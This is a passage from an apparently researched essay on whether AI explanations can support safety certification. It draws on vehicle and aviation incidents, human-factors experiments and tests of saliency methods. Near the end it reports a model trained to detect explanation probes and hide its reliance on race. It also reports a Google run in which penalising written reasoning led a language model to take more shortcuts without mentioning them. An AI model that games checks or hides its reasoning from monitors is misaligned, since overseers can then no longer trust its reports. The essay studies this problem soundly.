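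California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The state's utilities commission later imposed a $112,500 penalty on Cruise for withholding information. Besides the $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

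These penalties were for hiding what had happened, not for using an unexplained network. Cruise would presumably have faced them even if it had already corrected the software, so the demand came from a duty of openness. But that duty also serves safety, because a regulator that doesn't know a car can drag someone can't decide whether to leave hundreds of similar cars on the road. In this case, safety and transparency required the same disclosure.

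### School buses in Austin

A more recent case involved no injuries. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar incidents, some of which happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to change their software again. The district reported further incidents, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

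The district already had video from its bus cameras, so it didn't need Waymo to tell it what the cars had done. It asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when buses were picking up and dropping off children, which would have removed most of the danger without an explanation. Waymo declined. A company that rejects a simple restriction and relies on a software fix instead has to show that it has found the cause, and each new incident makes that claim harder to believe.

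### Without a pilot

Unlike an aircraft with a pilot, a robo-taxi has no trained person on board who could act on an explanation. The company's remote staff may need explanations when they help a car, but most of the demand comes instead from the engineers who correct the car, the investigators who reconstruct its failures and the public who share the road with it. The ISO standards serve the engineers and assessors best. The public depends mainly on reporting duties and on officials who pass on what they learn. A driver, in cars that still have one, can act on an explanation but has had no training comparable to a pilot's, so experiments are needed to find out whether explanations on the dashboard prevent accidents.

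## Whether explanations help operators prevent accidents

An explanation controls a hazard only if it changes what somebody does. In the landing example, the pilot had to catch 90% of the wrong guidance that the monitor missed. A display could make the pilot trust the aid more, or understand it better, without helping the pilot catch more of that wrong guidance.

Experimenters often measure trust, usually with a questionnaire. Higher trust is useful when the system's advice is right, but it is dangerous when the advice is wrong. Some experimenters also test understanding by asking people what the system is doing. Fewer give people wrong advice and count how often they reject it, although only this test measures whether an explanation protects people from a faulty system.

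Arguments for explanation in aviation can confuse getting pilots to accept an AI's advice with helping them judge when to reject it. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that classroom theory alone won't let pilots follow an opaque AI's reasoning, so the AI must also explain itself, and that pilots will reject its advice if they don't come to trust it. This suggests explanations will make pilots accept more advice. If explanations are required for safety, they must also make pilots more likely to reject advice that is wrong.

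### Right advice and wrong advice

The most systematic evidence comes from a series of Australian experiments in which novices choose drones for missions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. A computer aid recommended one of two drones, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The aid was wrong on a quarter of the missions.

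In one half of the session, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed the aid's calculation, with a bar graph for each of the three and a symbol for every factor the aid had included, such as rain. This let students see many of the aid's errors. For example, if the aid had left out rain, the map showed a rain symbol but the graph didn't.

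Even so, the students did not reject wrong advice more often when they could see the calculation. They did accept correct advice more often, by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more.

The "accuracy" in the study's title refers partly to a statistic called sensitivity, which measures how well people distinguish right advice from wrong. A second statistic, bias, measures how ready they are to agree. Let H be the share of right advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice they accept, and let z convert a share into a position on the bell curve. Then

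sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where a lower bias value means a greater readiness to agree. Sensitivity can rise without anyone catching one more error. If H goes from 88% to 92% and F stays the same, sensitivity rises by 0.23.

Those values of H come from the first of two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, in which 73 people used an aid that was right 80% of the time. When they saw the calculation, they rejected wrong advice slightly less often, though this could have been due to chance, and their sensitivity didn't improve. In a second experiment, with 88 students, showing the calculation also raised acceptance of right advice but not rejection of wrong advice. The researchers then pooled these results with those of four earlier experiments. On average, showing the calculation improved sensitivity, speed, workload and trust, but did not reliably change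 how often people rejected wrong advice.

Studies of other tasks suggest the same thing. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested an aid that recommends manoeuvres to avoid ship collisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written reasons for an AI's advice, and warns against reading its result as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

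| Study | Accepted right advice, without and with explanation | Rejected wrong advice, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Higher with explanation | No significant difference |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, first experiment | 88% and 92% | No significant difference |
| Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg | Not compared here | 48.7% and 39.4%, not significant |
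| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% and 74.6% | 40.0% and 37.7%, not significant |

A non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect. Participants saw only about ten wrong recommendations per type of display in each of the two experiments with an 80% reliable aid, and the ship study had eight in total. But if explanations were a strong defence against wrong advice, at least one of these studies should have shown it.

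Explanations can still improve safety by making people less likely to reject correct advice. In the 2025 drone experiment, people rejected 12% of the correct advice without the calculation and 8% with it. If a display reduced unsafe overrides by the same proportion in the landing example, accidents caused by those overrides would fall from 10⁻⁷ to about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per landing, even though the pilot would catch no more of the wrong guidance than before.

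### Why errors get through

A plausible reason can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which people tended to believe long written explanations without checking whether they were accurate or consistent. It therefore proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, since a sceptical user is more likely to examine them.

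Checking also takes effort. When participants in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* could choose whether to see the calculation, they chose to on only 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, although it took no extra time and added little clutter. They chose it more often for missions they found difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Reminders don't seem to help. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the system prompted people whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully, but their decisions got no more accurate.

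In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved people's decisions only when the aid also made a recommendation. They had expected the information to help most when there was no recommendation, and people did appear to scrutinise it more closely in that case.

People check more when they expect errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an earlier drone experiment in which showing the calculation did help people reject wrong advice, but only when they knew the aid was relatively unreliable. This is a problem for safety-critical systems, which must be reliable to be approved. A pilot who makes 200 landings a year with an aid that errs once in 10,000 landings would get wrong guidance about once in 50 years, whereas the students got it every four or five missions.

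An explanation might therefore work better if it also indicated when the pilot should look. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with 30 pilots flying simulated encounters with ice. An aid advised them on where the ice was forming and how to respond. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often and had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability.

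In that study, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low, so pilots did well to reject all low-confidence advice. Some reported doing so, which meant they also rejected some correct advice. In the 2024 drone experiment, the aid was still right 60% of the time when its confidence was low. Low confidence led students to reject more of both the wrong and the correct advice, and they gained nothing overall. A confidence display seems most useful when it identifies advice that is more likely to be wrong than right. It then works much like a runtime monitor that alerts the pilot, who doesn't need to know how the system reached its answer.

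### Pilots and controllers

Students in a laboratory are a poor substitute for pilots, who know the task and have more at stake. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies of experts in nuclear control rooms, ship navigation and other realistic settings, which generally found that the experts performed better with more transparency. Practice may be part of the reason they benefited. In the second experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the calculation improved sensitivity for people who saw it in the last block of missions, but not for those who saw it in the first.

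In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators as they tracked a target, watched warning lights, answered radio calls and managed fuel all at once. Software could take over some tasks when it estimated that the workload was too high. In two of the four ten-minute sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would take over.

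Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and made multitasking harder because it was one more thing to scan. They recommend showing it only on demand or in quieter phases. This explanation is plausible, but their averages are hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Aviators rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 with or without the panel. Their average multitasking score (higher is better) was 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without. They were also better at predicting what would happen next with the panel, although Vogl and colleagues write the opposite. However, they understood the current situation slightly less well with the panel, scoring 0.70 against 0.78 without it.

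How the software took control had a clearer effect on understanding. Aviators scored 0.84 when the software suggested taking over a task and let them decide, and 0.64 when it took over without asking. One question was about which tasks the software had recently handled, which is easier to answer for someone who switched them over by hand. Asking for consent can inform a pilot as well as an explanation might, if there is time to ask. The study didn't test whether explanations or requests for consent helped aviators catch a dangerous error.

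Air traffic controllers have more time than a pilot near the ground and can use more detailed explanations. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, gave 11 experts and 10 students an algorithm that proposed ways to keep aircraft apart. A plain display showed the proposed routes, the orders to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. A second version added a heat map, showing in green where a different route would also be safe and in red where it would bring aircraft within seven nautical miles of each other. A controller who wondered why the algorithm had turned an aircraft right could see at once what a left turn would have done.

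Brain recordings suggested a slightly lower workload with the heat map, and controllers said they were more willing to use the tool. Yet in interviews the experts preferred the plain version. They feared the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information, and thought it better suited to training and planning. Students were more open to it, which fits EASA's expectation that novices need more detail. Cartocci and colleagues measured workload and acceptance, so their results don't show whether a controller would have spotted a bad proposal.

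A smaller study addresses that question more directly. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud while they watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft relevant to each agent's decisions. One controller noticed that an agent was treating an aircraft as a concern even though it was catching up with another at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". The controller could recognise the excess caution because the display showed a specific judgement to compare with their own. These were early design sessions with no comparison group, but they suggest why expertise matters, since a novice wouldn't have known that 12 knots was too little to worry about.

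More detail isn't always better, even for experts. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another agent, with a replay that links each conflict to the agent's chosen strategy and the resulting route changes. The designers intend the replay for training and for checking the agent, because that much detail would burden controllers during routine work.

### Seven seconds at the wheel

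Drivers have the least time and training. In driving simulators, both *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) and *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) used takeover requests that came seven seconds before a collision. A 15-word explanation, spoken at a normal rate of about 2.5 words per second, would take six of those seconds. The driver also has to stop doing something else, find the danger and decide whether to brake or steer. Stabilising the steering afterwards can take around 35 seconds.

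Short explanations can help drivers, depending on what they say. In 2015 Jeamin Koo and colleagues at Stanford put 64 people in a simulated car that could brake by itself. Some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and others heard both or neither. People who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only why drove better and liked the message more. Hearing both led to the safest driving but annoyed people.

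The message "Obstacle ahead" probably helped because drivers then knew where to look. It is closer to a warning about the road than to an explanation of how the car's software reached its decision. Because the message was true, the experiment also doesn't show whether drivers would notice a car braking for an obstacle that wasn't there.

The timing of an explanation affects trust and understanding differently. Na Du and colleagues reported in 2019 that 32 people trusted an automated car more when it explained its actions before acting than when it explained them afterwards. In a 2018 experiment with 40 drivers, Moritz Körber and colleagues explained takeover requests after the event, which improved drivers' understanding of the system but not their trust in it. An explanation given after an accident can't prevent it, but it might prepare the driver for the next takeover.

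Recent work has moved towards simpler signals. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) used a buzzer and the text "Please take over" in its takeover experiment, and cites earlier evidence that information about the risk improves on this. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary human intervention in an automated vehicle. The drone experiments showed the same kind of benefit, with people leaving correct automation alone more often.

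### The Boeing 737 MAX

Most of these experiments concern systems that give advice. The FAA uses "information automation" for systems that calculate and present information, and "control automation" for systems that fly some part of the aircraft, such as an autopilot. The function behind the 737 MAX crashes was control automation.

Boeing added the function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, with the FAA's agreement.

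In October 2018, a replacement angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who did so less effectively. All 189 people on board died. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training, its reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the absence of an alert that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, that alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

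Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as Major, the same class that Balduzzi and colleagues give to wrong guidance from the advisory landing aid. Both ratings depend on the pilot noticing and handling the fault. Boeing assumed that crews would recognise a known emergency, a tail motor that won't stop, and react within about four seconds. According to a committee of the US House of Representatives, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

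The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The Lion Air crew faced a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude at the same time. MCAS also stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches on the control column, then started again five seconds later, so it didn't look like the continuous movement in the standard emergency. Pilots who had learned about MCAS in training would have had a better chance of recognising this pattern. A message explaining it during the flight would have competed with the other alarms.

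The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, with a different crew. That crew knew nothing about MCAS either, but with a third pilot in the cockpit they switched off the tail's electric motor and landed safely. They needed to know how to stop the tail moving, but not why it was moving. But their fault report left out some of the most important symptoms, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned how serious the problem was. A fuller explanation after landing might have saved flight 610.

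After that crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to a similar failure, and Boeing told them about MCAS, but these written explanations were not enough to prevent a second crash. In March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The American board agreed that MCAS contributed but said the crew's handling of the aircraft, including its speed, did too.

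Boeing's redesign of MCAS works even if the crew doesn't understand the system. The new version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. Before the aircraft returned to service in the United States in late 2020, the FAA also required a working disagreement alert and simulator training. The redesign removed most of the hazard, as Bloomfield and Rushby would recommend, and information and training help crews handle the rest.

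Many pilots were angry that Boeing hadn't told them about a function that could move their controls. Their complaint, like the transparency view, doesn't depend on whether the information would have prevented either crash.

### The FAA-sponsored guidance

The FAA-sponsored *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different part of aviation. It covers information automation for air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance, and concentrates on tools that help people make decisions by generating alerts, helping to diagnose faults or recommending plans.

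These uses call for different information. A controller who gets a conflict alert needs to know which aircraft are involved and how much time is left to act. A technician tracing a fault needs the observations that count against the suggested cause as well as those that support it, because supporting evidence alone can make a wrong suggestion look right. Someone weighing a recommended plan needs to see the alternatives and any factors missing from the tool's analysis, such as a storm's recent change of direction.

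Three of the authors had studied these problems for decades. Sarter ran the icing study with McGuirl. In 1987, Emilie Roth and two colleagues studied technicians who used a computer to diagnose faulty equipment. Those who worked actively on the problem did better than those who just followed the computer's instructions. Ten years later, Philip Smith and colleagues found that an early recommendation from a flight-planning tool influenced how experienced users assessed the situation and the alternatives, even when the recommendation was poor. A tool that shows the evidence before its answer might reduce this effect, although the drone experiments provide no evidence that information works better without a recommendation.

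The intended readers include the engineers and managers who develop or buy AI for the FAA. *Human Factors Guidance for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of AI/ML*, a TRB listing for a closely related project, gives the aim as helping the FAA's Air Traffic Organization avoid pitfalls. This organisation runs most American air traffic control, so the FAA is the customer as well as the regulator. It could write controllers' needs for explanations into a purchase contract without waiting for a law or certification rule.

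### Which explanations the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for information that people learn before they need it. Crews should know what the automation can do, when it will act and how to stop it, as airline crews do with TCAS. This evidence comes more from accidents and long practice than from controlled trials. The Ethiopian crash shows that crews also need to practise the response.

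When people have only seconds, short messages about the situation work better than reasons. "Obstacle ahead" and a confidence display that reliably flags bad advice both direct attention to the danger. When an expert has minutes, showing the alternatives or the aircraft that a system treated as relevant seems useful. So far, though, researchers have shown only that such displays help controllers understand or accept a system.

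Giving reasons for a recommendation mainly helps people accept good advice. A manufacturer can cite evidence of this to support a display meant to prevent unsafe overrides, but not to show that pilots will catch wrong guidance. To show that, it would have to test pilots on errors that the monitor misses and the pilots don't expect.

Each pilot can be truly surprised only once, because after the first error they will be looking for the next. To show with 95% confidence that pilots catch at least 90% of such errors, the manufacturer would need to test 29 pilots if all of them caught the error, or 46 if one missed it. It would also need a comparison group without the display to show that the explanation helped.

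## Whether explanation methods are good enough to serve as certification evidence

Drivers in the Stanford simulator heard "Obstacle ahead" only when there was an obstacle, and students in the drone experiments saw the calculation the aid had actually made. A certifier can't assume that an explanation of a neural network is equally accurate, because a saliency map or a ranking of inputs is itself calculated, and that calculation can misrepresent the network. A wrong explanation would be worse than none if it persuaded the certifier to approve an unsafe system.

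### Taking patients off ventilators

Jia and colleagues worked out in detail how explanations could support a safety case. Their neural network takes 25 facts about an intensive care patient, such as heart rate, sedation and ventilator settings, and predicts whether the patient will be ready to come off mechanical ventilation within the next hour. They trained it on MIMIC-III, a database of records from a Boston hospital. The safety requirement is that the prediction is timely, because doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, and a patient who stays on the ventilator too long is more likely to develop complications such as pneumonia.

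The researchers first had to justify using an opaque model. They compared six kinds of model by the chance that each would rank a randomly chosen patient who is ready above one who isn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Their convolutional network scored 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) and 0.808 for a decision tree. On these scores, Rudin's rule against opaque models wouldn't apply, because no interpretable model did equally well. But a random forest, which combines many decision trees and usually beats a single one, scored only 0.748. Some of the alternatives may therefore have been poorly tuned, which makes the comparison hard to rely on.

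They then used an explanation method to decide which patients to train on. Some patients in the database had needed the tube back within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained with these patients wrongly predicted that the test patient was ready to have the tube removed.

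To find out why, they estimated how much each training patient z had contributed to the error on the test patient:

influence(z) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the network's error on a patient, ∇L is how that error changes as the network's weights change, and H describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. A positive value means that giving z more weight in training would have increased the error on the test patient. With the formula, engineers don't have to retrain the network once for every patient they want to leave out.

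Three of the 15 most harmful training patients had needed the tube back. That is weak evidence by itself, because if a fifth of all training patients had needed it back, we would expect about three by chance. But among the most influential of these patients, more had worsened the prediction than improved it, and Jia and colleagues left the whole group out of the final network's training data. The influence estimates may also be inaccurate. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported in 2021 that such estimates work fairly well for shallow networks but are often wrong for deep ones.

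### Where the explanations entered the safety argument

A second method, DeepLIFT, ranked the 25 inputs by importance. It compares each network unit's response to a patient's data with its response to a reference case, then traces the difference back to the inputs. Sedation ranked first, followed by the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Clinicians found the ranking sensible, and it broadly matched a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

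The ranking depends on the reference case, which combined the lowest value of every input in the data and probably doesn't resemble any real patient. The researchers also averaged the scores over all patients, which can hide an input that matters a lot for a few of them.

The third method generated counterfactuals. The network strongly predicted that a 78-year-old woman should stay on the ventilator, and the method found three altered versions of her record that reversed the prediction. All three included a successful breathing test, a different ventilator mode and a lower pressure setting. The smallest change involved five inputs. Jia and colleagues took this as a sign that the prediction was robust for this patient, since no single odd reading would reverse it.

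But three examples can't show that no smaller change exists. There are 15,275 ways to choose between one and four of 25 inputs, and most inputs can take many values. Ruling out all of these changes would take a formal proof or an exhaustive search.

The results supported these claims in the safety argument:

| Claim | Evidence from an explanation | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training reflected the safety requirement | Influential training patients | Whether the pattern holds beyond one test patient |
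| Predictions rest on valid clinical factors | Ranking of inputs | Whether the ranking matches what the network computed |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals | Whether smaller changes, or other patients, would reverse a prediction |

Three of the argument's six items of evidence came from explanations, and two more were reasons for choosing the explanation methods. The argument therefore includes claims that the choice of method was reasonable, but no claim that the resulting explanations were faithful to the network. The clinicians' approval doesn't establish this either, because they could judge whether the ranking made medical sense but not whether it accurately reflected the network.

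Jia and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call for better ways to evaluate explanation methods, leave parts of the argument open, and say that the network would need further evidence, often including clinical trials, before anyone used it on patients.

### What experts in certification expect

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people with knowledge of both AI certification and explanation methods between January and March 2024. Many had seen the methods work. One had used them to find errors in a model for image data, and another to find bias in a model for text. Others said the methods had failed, mostly because users found the explanations too complex or the methods didn't suit the data. One had tested methods that couldn't reveal frequency patterns in time series, which would be a problem for monitoring an engine's vibrations.

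Nobody expected explanation methods to have a high impact on certification. The results look different, however, when the interviewees who actively research explanation methods are separated from the rest:

| Expected impact on certification | Researchers of explanation methods | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 3 |
| Low to medium | 0 | 3 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 |
| Medium to high | 1 | 0 |

The researchers may be more optimistic because they know the methods better, or because it is their field. With only 15 people, the difference could also be chance.

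The sample is also limited because all the interviewees came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the interviewers found them through their own networks. Fresz and colleagues doubt that more interviews with similarly informed people would have changed the main findings. That may be right, but we still don't know what an FAA certifier or a Japanese car assessor would say.

Almost all the interviewees agreed that explainability isn't truly measurable, or at least not without user studies. If a rule allows a detector to miss one pedestrian in 1,000, a certifier can refuse a detector that misses two. But a certifier has no such grounds for refusal if the rule is that the detector must be sufficiently explainable, unless somebody specifies how to measure that.

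Two interviewees raised the more basic problem that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standard but generally assume that the evidence itself is correct. A dishonest manufacturer could always submit a false test report, but with explanation methods even an honest one can submit false evidence without knowing it. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that its explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier has to examine how the manufacturer produced them. The second option requires certifiers who understand the methods in depth.

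The problem is worse because, according to interviewees, practitioners often choose whichever method is simplest to run. SHAP, a common choice, divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. The interviewees knew about published criticisms of SHAP and doubted its reliability, yet it remained popular because it was free and convenient.

### Evidence for safety and evidence for the law

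Delseny and colleagues had identified the same gap in 2021. They wrote that precise and correct explanations of a learned model could not be guaranteed, and that the field still lacked concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct. They suggested reconstructing a causal model of what the network does as one solution, but noted that a sufficiently complete causal model could replace the network, which is close to Rudin's objection.

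They distinguished explanations that help a system comply with safety requirements from those that help it comply with the law. Explanations for safety can give an authority confidence in the design or help an operator stay in control. What they have to contain depends on how autonomous the system is:

- If nobody supervises the system, engineers need explanations after a failure, to find its cause and to establish which other situations it affects.
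- If the system can hand over to a person, that person needs to know its function, its limits and what to do next. The network's internal logic isn't necessary and could slow the person down.
- If a person reviews each decision, the need depends on the time available. A doctor checking a diagnosis needs the reasons for it, while a driver mainly needs to know which object the car is reacting to.

On the legal side, they cited the GDPR and the EU expert group's guidelines, but thought it was too early to know how complete an explanation these would require. They assumed that explainability requirements in safety-critical systems would come mainly from safety, and that safety requirements would "probably exceed" transparency requirements.

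This was an assumption, but it is plausible for the correctness of explanations. Somebody refused a loan can be told that an income €5,000 higher would have changed the result. The lender can confirm this with one test, by running the application again with the higher income, because the explanation concerns only one decision. A certifier wants to know that a landing aid relies on the runway even in images that nobody has taken yet, which no single test can confirm. The assumption is less plausible for who receives an explanation, since the law can require one for people whom a safety analysis would leave out.

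### Testing for faithfulness

The most obvious test of a saliency map is to remove what it highlights. If a map shows that the landing aid relied on the runway's corners, covering the corners should change the output more than covering anything else. But a picture with blacked-out patches looks unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the network lost important information.

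In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues at Google addressed this by removing the pixels that each method rated most important, then retraining the network on the altered pictures so that it could get used to them. They measured how well the retrained network could still recognise the objects. For three widely used methods, removing the top-rated pixels reduced accuracy no more than removing pixels at random. Even with 90% of the pixels removed at random, the retrained network still identified about 64% of pictures, against about 77% for intact ones. However, a retrained network can learn to use different clues, so the result reflects the information in the pictures more than the original network's use of it.

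A simpler test is to break the network and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, which destroyed what it had learned. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed largely the same while the higher layers were randomised. The researchers pointed out that such maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without recognising objects.

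They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Some explanation methods still produced maps that traced the object's shape, as if the network had learned to recognise the object.

For the landing aid, this means that because a runway has strong edges, a map could outline it neatly and look right to a certifier even if the network never learned to recognise runways. Passing the test, as plain gradients and GradCAM do, shows only that a method's maps depend on what the network learned, which is a minimum requirement. The tests also don't always agree. Jia and colleagues note that another evaluation rated GradCAM highly but found plain gradients unremarkable.

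Certifiers most need to detect faults that nobody suspects. In 2022, Adebayo and three colleagues tested whether explanation methods can do this by training networks to rely on irrelevant signals. The methods were ineffective when the person using them didn't know which signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. With some methods, sound networks also appeared to rely on the irrelevant signal. Haze or colour grading in runway images, which worried Valentin and colleagues, could be just as hard to see.

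### Conflicting explanations

Two methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for a study published in 2022, and 21 of them said they often encountered this. The researchers then measured how much the methods disagreed. One of their measures is the share of each method's most important inputs that appear on both lists. If two methods each name five inputs and three are the same, the agreement is 60%.

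Some agreement between the two methods is due to chance. For the ventilator network, two lists of five drawn at random from its 25 inputs would share one input on average, or 20% of each list. A certifier would want agreement well above that. Even then, both methods could be wrong in the same way if they use similar approximations.

DeepLIFT and LIME can disagree without either being broken, because they measure slightly different things. DeepLIFT measures importance relative to a reference case, while LIME looks at small changes around one decision. The practical danger is that a manufacturer could run several methods and submit the best-looking result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of six methods has a 30% chance of making a faulty network look sound. If they err independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. A standard could prevent this selection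 fairly easily by requiring manufacturers to name the method before they see its results.

Deliberate deception would be harder to stop. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that based its decisions on race but looked harmless when explained with LIME or SHAP. Both methods explain a model by feeding it many slightly altered inputs. The model detected these artificial inputs and stopped using race, much as some diesel cars once detected emissions tests and changed how they ran. Fresz and colleagues cite this work as a reason for certifiers to worry about where explanations come from.

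### Designing systems to be explained

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are more optimistic. In *Explainable AI*, they call explainability a core instrument for certification and want regulators to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare this change to inspecting a structure instead of just loading it to see whether it holds. They would check explanations against known physics, observe how the explanations change under unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent ones as a sign that the model is uncertain.

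The first check is the most convincing, because it provides a standard independent of the explanation method. If an airflow model relies on something that violates conservation of energy, an engineer knows there is a fault. But no physical law specifies which pixels should matter in a picture of a runway, so the check is least useful for cameras. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation.

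SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project on AI for cars, trains and spacecraft, takes an engineering approach to the same goal, which HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* calls "explainability by design". Developers plan for explanations throughout the machine-learning process instead of adding them to a finished model, and fit them into an architecture that meets functional safety standards. This responds to the complaint that companies rarely integrate explanation methods into normal development. It could make explanations easier to produce and trace, but a certifier would still have to ask whether they were faithful to the model.

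A more ambitious idea is to use explanations in training. One expert interviewed by Fresz and colleagues was particularly hopeful about letting people correct a model's explanations and feeding the corrections back into the model. Jia and colleagues describe research on penalising a network during training if its explanation highlights the wrong region. This could teach the landing aid to rely on the runway, but it would fail if the landing aid learned only to produce maps that highlight the runway while still relying on the fields around it.

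Recent evidence from language models suggests that the second outcome is a real possibility. Many of these models write out their reasoning before answering, which resembles an explanation the system gives of itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning too. A shortcut here means earning a good score without properly doing the task.

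*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

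If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone relying on the written reasoning would have counted about 10% fewer shortcuts and concluded that the model was improving when it was getting worse. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

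The figures don't apply to a runway detector, which doesn't produce text, but the same problem arises with any system that developers train on the explanation a certifier later relies on. It can also arise when developers use the explanation only to decide whether to retrain. If a developer keeps retraining a pedestrian detector until its saliency maps pass the sort of criterion that ISO 21448 recommends, the maps become weaker evidence with each attempt.

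Examining a network's internal activity might avoid reliance on what the network writes. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, which has proved difficult, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

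AI models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down how. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These models are far larger and more general than a runway detector, and a complete account of a small network may be more achievable, though Valentin and colleagues considered one out of reach for their own network.

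### Finding a fault and ruling one out

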